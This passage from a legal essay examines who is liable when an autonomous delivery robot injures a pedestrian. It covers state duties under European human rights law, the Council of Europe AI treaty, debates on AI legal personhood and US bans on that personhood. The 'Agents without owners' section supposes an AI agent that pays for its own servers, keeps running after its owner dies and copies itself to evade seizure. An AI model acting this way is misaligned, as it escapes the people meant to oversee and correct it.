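In Europe, people can sometimes hold the state to a duty to protect them. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that states must act to protect life as well as refrain from killing people. Lawyers call such duties to act *positive obligations*.

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and eventually shot him and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The Court held that a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The family lost on this point because the police had not had enough evidence of such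 a risk. They won on another, because the English courts had thrown out their negligence claim without hearing the facts. (The Strasbourg court later accepted that it had misunderstood English negligence law.)

This test would not help Ana. Nobody knew that a robot was about to hit *her*, and the robot committed no crime.

*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) is more promising because it concerns dangerous activities rather than identified victims. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court held that a state must have laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter threats to life from any activity, public or private. For dangerous industrial activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation, safety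 and supervision, and the public must be able to get information about the risks. The state must also have a way to find out what went wrong and who was responsible when people die. Turkey had failed on several of these points. Its courts had given two mayors suspended fines of less than 10 euros each and had awarded the applicant compensation that was still unpaid.

Delivery robots are much less dangerous than a methane-filled tip, but the Court has applied similar principles to ordinary traffic. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v Romania* (2019), it held that states must take suitable measures to keep roads safe and have a legal system that can establish the facts of serious accidents and hold those at fault to account. If nobody caused the harm intentionally, a civil lawsuit can be enough. If Ana's country had let robots onto the pavements without testing or supervision, and one had nearly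 killed her, she could argue that the state had breached its duty to *her*. For less serious injuries, she would probably have to rely on the right to respect for private life, which also protects physical integrity. But if the regulator had set reasonable standards and the robot met them, one injury in 40 million deliveries would hardly prove a violation.

The US Supreme Court took a different position in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse and had once taken him into temporary custody, but they returned him to his father. The Court ruled six to three that the county had not violated his constitutional rights. The majority reasoned that the Due Process Clause restrains the state from taking life and liberty without due process,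 but generally does not oblige it to protect people from one another. It made an exception for people in state custody, and some lower courts make another where officials created the danger.

An American Ana would therefore have little chance of arguing that the Constitution required her state to regulate robots or compensate her, though the *DeShaney* majority noted that a state was free to create such liability by legislation if its people wanted it. A US statute does give people injured by vaccines a claim to payment without having to prove fault. European human rights law gives Ana a claim to reasonable regulation, but not to a robot fund.

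### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which produced the European Convention, has also drawn up a treaty on AI. Article 14 requires each party to ensure that people have accessible and effective remedies when activities involving AI systems violate their human rights. Parties must ensure that relevant information about important systems is recorded and, where appropriate, given to the people affected, in enough detail for them to contest decisions. They must also give people an effective way to complain to the authorities.

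These provisions address Ana's need for an explanation more directly than most liability law does. But a state must provide remedies only to the extent that its existing international obligations require them, so the article mainly applies older human rights duties to AI. It also concerns human rights violations, and an accident that happens despite proper care and regulation may not be one. Each party has some choice about how it deals with private companies, and the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them through its AI Act.

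The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026, it had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. Even when the treaty takes effect, it will not create an international court where Ana could take her complaint.

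### Paying, regulating and hearing the case

People who say that the state should answer for harm from autonomous systems may mean that it has a duty to pay victims, to regulate the systems, or to give victims somewhere to bring their claims. Whether an individual can enforce one of these duties depends on the source of the duty.

| Duty of the state | European Convention | US Constitution | A statute |
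|---|---|---|---|
| To pay | only to redress the state's own violation | no general duty | yes, if it entitles victims to payment |
| To regulate | yes, but only if safeguards were seriously inadequate | no general duty | sometimes, if it sets a definite requirement |
| To provide a forum | yes, for claims with some basis in national law | yes, for claims the law already recognises | yes, if it creates a right of appeal |

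A duty to regulate leaves the government a great deal of choice. Ana might persuade the Strasbourg court that her country's safeguards were inadequate, but she could not ordinarily get the court to order a particular speed limit or kind of sensor. She would also have to go through her own country's courts first, and could complain only about the state, not the operator.

The duty to provide a forum has a different limit. The Convention's right to a fair hearing protects access to a court for people who have at least an arguable claim under national law, but it does not let the Strasbourg court create one. If the law of Ana's country plainly requires fault, the state fulfils its duty when a judge listens to her and examines the evidence, even if the judge finds that everyone took care and awards her nothing.

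A duty to pay would help her most, but it is the duty she is least able to make the state accept. Once a statute creates a fund that must compensate people in her position, she can demand the money and appeal if the fund refuses. Until then, her best legal argument in Europe is that the state failed to provide an effective inquiry. She may have such a claim if the state licensed ten thousand robots without requiring them to record what they did, and no one can now establish why one of them nearly killed her. Any damages would be for that failure, and might be much less than 200,000 euros.

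## Making the machine itself a duty-bearer

A statute that can make a fund owe Ana 200,000 euros could also make the robot, *R*, owe it. *D(R)* would then be true, and so would *C(R)*. Ana would have an orthodox claim-right against the robot that hit her, and correlativity would still hold. Hohfeld might have objected, since he thought that even a company's rights and duties are really those of the people behind it. But legislatures have long treated companies as parties in their own right. A company needs three things before anyone can usefully sue it.

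| What the debtor needs | How a company gets it | How a robot might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal capacity to owe duties | registration under company law | a statute that recognises the robot |
| Assets | shareholders' capital, earnings, insurance | a deposit from its operator, a share of the delivery fees, insurance |
| Someone to act for it in court | directors, who hire lawyers | a guardian, as a small child has |

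Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights or owe legal duties. It doesn't require understanding, so even a shell company with no staff is a legal person. Moral agency is the ability to judge what is right and act on that judgement, which most adults have and shell companies don't. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* draws a related distinction between persons the law recognises, such as human beings, and persons it creates for convenience, such as companies. A robot made a legal person so that it could pay Ana would be in the second group.

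### List's comparison with corporations

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine could have moral agency as well, because some companies already do:

1. An intentional agent has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and acts on both. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents of this kind, which is a provisional reason to think that they are.
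2. A company can do harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the prosecutions failed. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap.
3. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choice. Some companies meet these conditions with the help of compliance departments and ethics committees.
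4. Electronic hardware is no barrier in principle to meeting the same conditions.
5. So regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system meets them, or if legal representatives take over its responsibility in full. Assets or insurance may have to back either arrangement.

One objection to the fourth step is that a company can discuss moral reasons only because its members can, and a robot has no members. List replies that the whole system must respond to reasons, but how it does so doesn't matter. This reply seems right, though limited. Language models can now discuss the ethics of an action at length, but producing good reasons is easier than acting on them. Ana's robot only steers, so it fails the third step, and under List's proposal its legal representatives would take over the duty to pay her.

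List treats legal personhood as a separate and less demanding matter. He would grant it to a machine only if doing so served those who matter in their own right, mainly human beings. He also says it would not excuse the people who designed, authorised or operated the machine, since a company's legal personhood doesn't excuse its directors.

In the same 2017 resolution that proposed a robot fund, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines. The Commission never proposed the status, and its expert group concluded in 2019 that existing persons could bear the liability. In 2020 the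 Parliament asked for strict liability for operators and said that AI systems have no legal personality.

Academic opinion remains mostly sceptical. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, finds that neither practical convenience nor moral worth yet justifies personhood for AI. *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) prefers strict liability shared by producers and users.

### Autonomous weapons as employees

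Rivers (2026), in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, disagrees with the sceptics. Her central case is an army that carefully deploys an autonomous weapon at least as good as a human soldier at telling fighters from civilians. The weapon attacks civilians anyway. She argues as follows:

1. Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and courts have extended this rule to relationships that resemble employment. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen carelessly injured a member of staff, and the prison service was liable.
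2. The weapon's relationship to the army is similar. The army assigns it tasks, benefits from them, and creates the risk that it will carry them out wrongly.
3. But an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a wrong, and something without legal duties cannot commit one.
4. Soldiers have a legal duty not to direct attacks against civilians. When a weapon replaces a soldier, that duty vanishes, although the civilians have lost none of their moral rights.
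5. A legal person only has to *function* as one. It must represent its surroundings, pursue goals and act on them, and it must face morally significant choices with enough understanding and control. Rivers thinks such a weapon would qualify.
6. So the law should give the weapon the soldier's duty. An attack on civilians would breach it, and the army would have to pay.

For Rivers, the weapon's duty is "derivative", meaning that the law imposes it for its benefits. A court would not have to ask what the weapon intended, and Rivers doesn't claim that the weapon deserves blame.

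She considers the objection that a psychotic soldier who killed the civilians would have an insanity defence and no one would owe reparations, so perhaps the law is right to treat the weapon the same way. She answers that the soldier has a duty and an excuse for breaching it, whereas the weapon has no duty to breach, so in its case the law fails to recognise that anyone's rights were at stake.

The first two steps are persuasive, because an army shouldn't be able to avoid paying victims by replacing its soldiers with machines. The third is less persuasive, because Huberman reaches a similar result for machines that are not legal persons, and a legislature could give the army a duty to ensure that its weapons do not attack civilians. Rivers wants the law to describe such deaths as violations rather than accidents, but a breach of the army's own duty would also be a violation, and the army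 has officers who can understand what it did.

If delivery robots had a comparable duty not to run into pedestrians, the operator would have to pay Ana even in the blinding glare case, just as it would under strict liability. Rivers is sympathetic to extending her argument beyond weapons but doesn't work out the extension.

### Agents without owners

Rivers's solution needs an employer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, are more concerned with agents that have none. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms someone. Their argument goes like this:

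1. Personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies hand out to solve practical problems, and they can hand out parts of it separately. An agent could be open to lawsuits without having a vote.
2. The simplest solution is to require every agent to have an owner or guardian. This fails when the owner has died or is hiding behind anonymous companies, or when the guardian has disappeared.
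3. Maritime law has long had a similar problem, because a ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or impossible to trace. A court can therefore arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims.
4. So the law should let victims proceed against an ownerless agent itself. It would need a registered identity, and a court could seize its money, stop its software or revoke the registration that allows it to do business.

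Where an owner exists, Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner let a slave trade with, and the owner was liable for those dealings only up to the value of the fund. The modern version would be capital or insurance registered to the agent.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* disputes the comparison with ships. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, the court asserted authority over property, but nobody thought the wine had legal duties. On this view, suing a thing is a way to reach the interests of absent or unknown owners.

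American maritime law, however, has allowed a victim to claim against a ship whose owner owed her nothing. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court allowed recovery against a ship for a collision caused by a pilot whom the law had forced its owner to take on board, and it later held that owners in this position are not personally liable. The careless pilot did owe the victim compensation, but he often could not have paid it. Selling the ship therefore helped people whose duty-bearer could not pay, whereas Ana has no duty-bearer at all. And since the victim's money came from the sale, it hardly mattered to her whether the court called the ship a person.

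A ship is also valuable and hard to copy. A court that seizes an agent's software may find that nobody will buy it and that a duplicate is running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues compare this problem to owners closing an indebted company and opening a new one. They propose that registers record which agent created which, and that model providers refuse to serve sanctioned agents. That could work reasonably well for agents that depend on a few large providers, but less well for those running on models that anyone can download.

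### What a machine's debt is worth

Suppose a statute makes each of the 10,000 delivery robots a legal person with a deposit of 5,000 euros, and the operator no longer owes anything. Ana now has a duty-bearer to sue, but when she wins she collects only the robot's 5,000 euros, or 2.5 per cent of her loss, and she cannot recover the rest from the operator.

Each robot's deposit would have to be 200,000 euros to cover Ana's loss. Nobody knows which robot will hit someone, so every robot would need the full amount, and the operator would have to set aside 2 billion euros to cover one expected injury a year. With a shared pool, 800,000 euros would be enough to give a 99 per cent chance of paying everyone. Any sensible operator would therefore insure the robots, and Ana would be relying on the insurer.

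Critics call a thinly funded machine a "liability shield". Rivers replies that personhood does the opposite, because it makes the organisation behind the machine liable. That is true if the law treats the machine as an employee. But the critics are right if the law treats it as a subsidiary, because a parent company isn't normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Katherine Forrest, a lawyer and former judge, says that whether liability passes up to a parent would depend on several things, including whether the two had kept up the formalities of separate companies. A statute that only made robots legal persons would leave open whether they are treated as employees or subsidiaries, and operators would have good reason to argue that they are subsidiaries.

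Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, tries to avoid the problem by having each AI system act through an operating company owned by a human-controlled holding company, which would be liable in the last resort. This would protect victims, but only because a human-controlled company would answer for the harm. Brensing also describes an earlier dispute over whether American law already allows software to run a limited liability company by itself. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that in theory it does, and Lynn LoPucki warned that people would use such companies to evade responsibility.

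A Canadian tribunal has ruled on a small case in which a company tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot said. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

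The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it wouldn't have helped Ana, because it depended on a finding that Air Canada was at fault for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. But the case shows that a company may be tempted to treat its software as a separate party when a customer complains, even over a few hundred dollars.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out the shield in advance by barring legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

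Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said it would mean that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The bill then stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). An Ohio bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. Evans's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes it as an attempt to outlaw the defence that "the AI did it". The Regulatory Review listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington as pending in June.

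Some of these measures have little to do with accidents. Washington's bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give legal rights to a river, and it covers AI along with weather and astronomical objects. Ohio's would also declare that AI systems are not conscious. That is unnecessary for this purpose, since companies are legal persons and no one thinks they are conscious. The Regulatory Review's article objects that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or requires legislators to revisit the question as the science changes.

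Like the new section of California's Civil Code, a bar on personhood removes an excuse without creating a duty. If everyone took care, Ana could still be owed nothing in Utah. Such bars also rule out part of what Leibo and colleagues propose for ownerless agents, though a court might still be able to seize an agent's funds as property.

### Whether people want to punish machines

An early survey, posted in 2020, suggests that people have inconsistent feelings about whether a victim would get some satisfaction from seeing a court condemn the machine itself. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 US residents online. Each read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or fully autonomously.

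On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54. Those who read about a machine also answered questions on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rejected the ideas that punishing it would deter it (−0.75) or satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89), though they thought it might learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They most strongly opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96), which a machine needs in order to compensate anyone.

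Lima and colleagues repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244 people and got similar results. No one else seems to have replicated it, and participants answered before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so attitudes may have changed. The study asked participants about harms to other people, and someone in Ana's position might feel more strongly about punishment, or might care only about her hospital bills.

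### What Ana would gain

Suppose Ana's country made the robot a legal person, liable without fault, and required it to carry insurance. She would sue the robot, its guardian would appear in court, and its insurer would pay her 200,000 euros. If the country instead made the operator strictly liable and required the operator to carry insurance, she would receive the same sum, quite possibly from the same insurer. Compulsory liability insurance alone would not be enough, because such a policy normally pays only when the insured party is liable. Ana receives the money because liability does not require fault, and a legislature can impose that liability on the operator, or directly on the insurer, without making the robot a person.

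Giving the robot legal personhood could make it harder for the injured person to get an explanation. Someone would still have to retrieve and interpret the robot's logs, and an operator that was no longer the defendant might refer her to the robot instead of helping. If the robot had legal personhood but no moral agency, it could play her a recorded apology but could not mean it.

A future robot that met List's conditions might offer her something that no insurance policy provides. If it could consider her complaint, recognise that she was entitled to make it, and behave differently as a result, her demand would have a suitable addressee in Darwall's sense. The robot could answer her because it had moral agency, and it would not need property or legal status to do so.

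The case for legal personhood is stronger where an agent has outlived its owner. Such an agent stays insured only if someone renews its policy. The agent could do this itself if the law let it make contracts and hold money, but a court could also appoint a trustee to do it, as courts already do for the property of people who have died.
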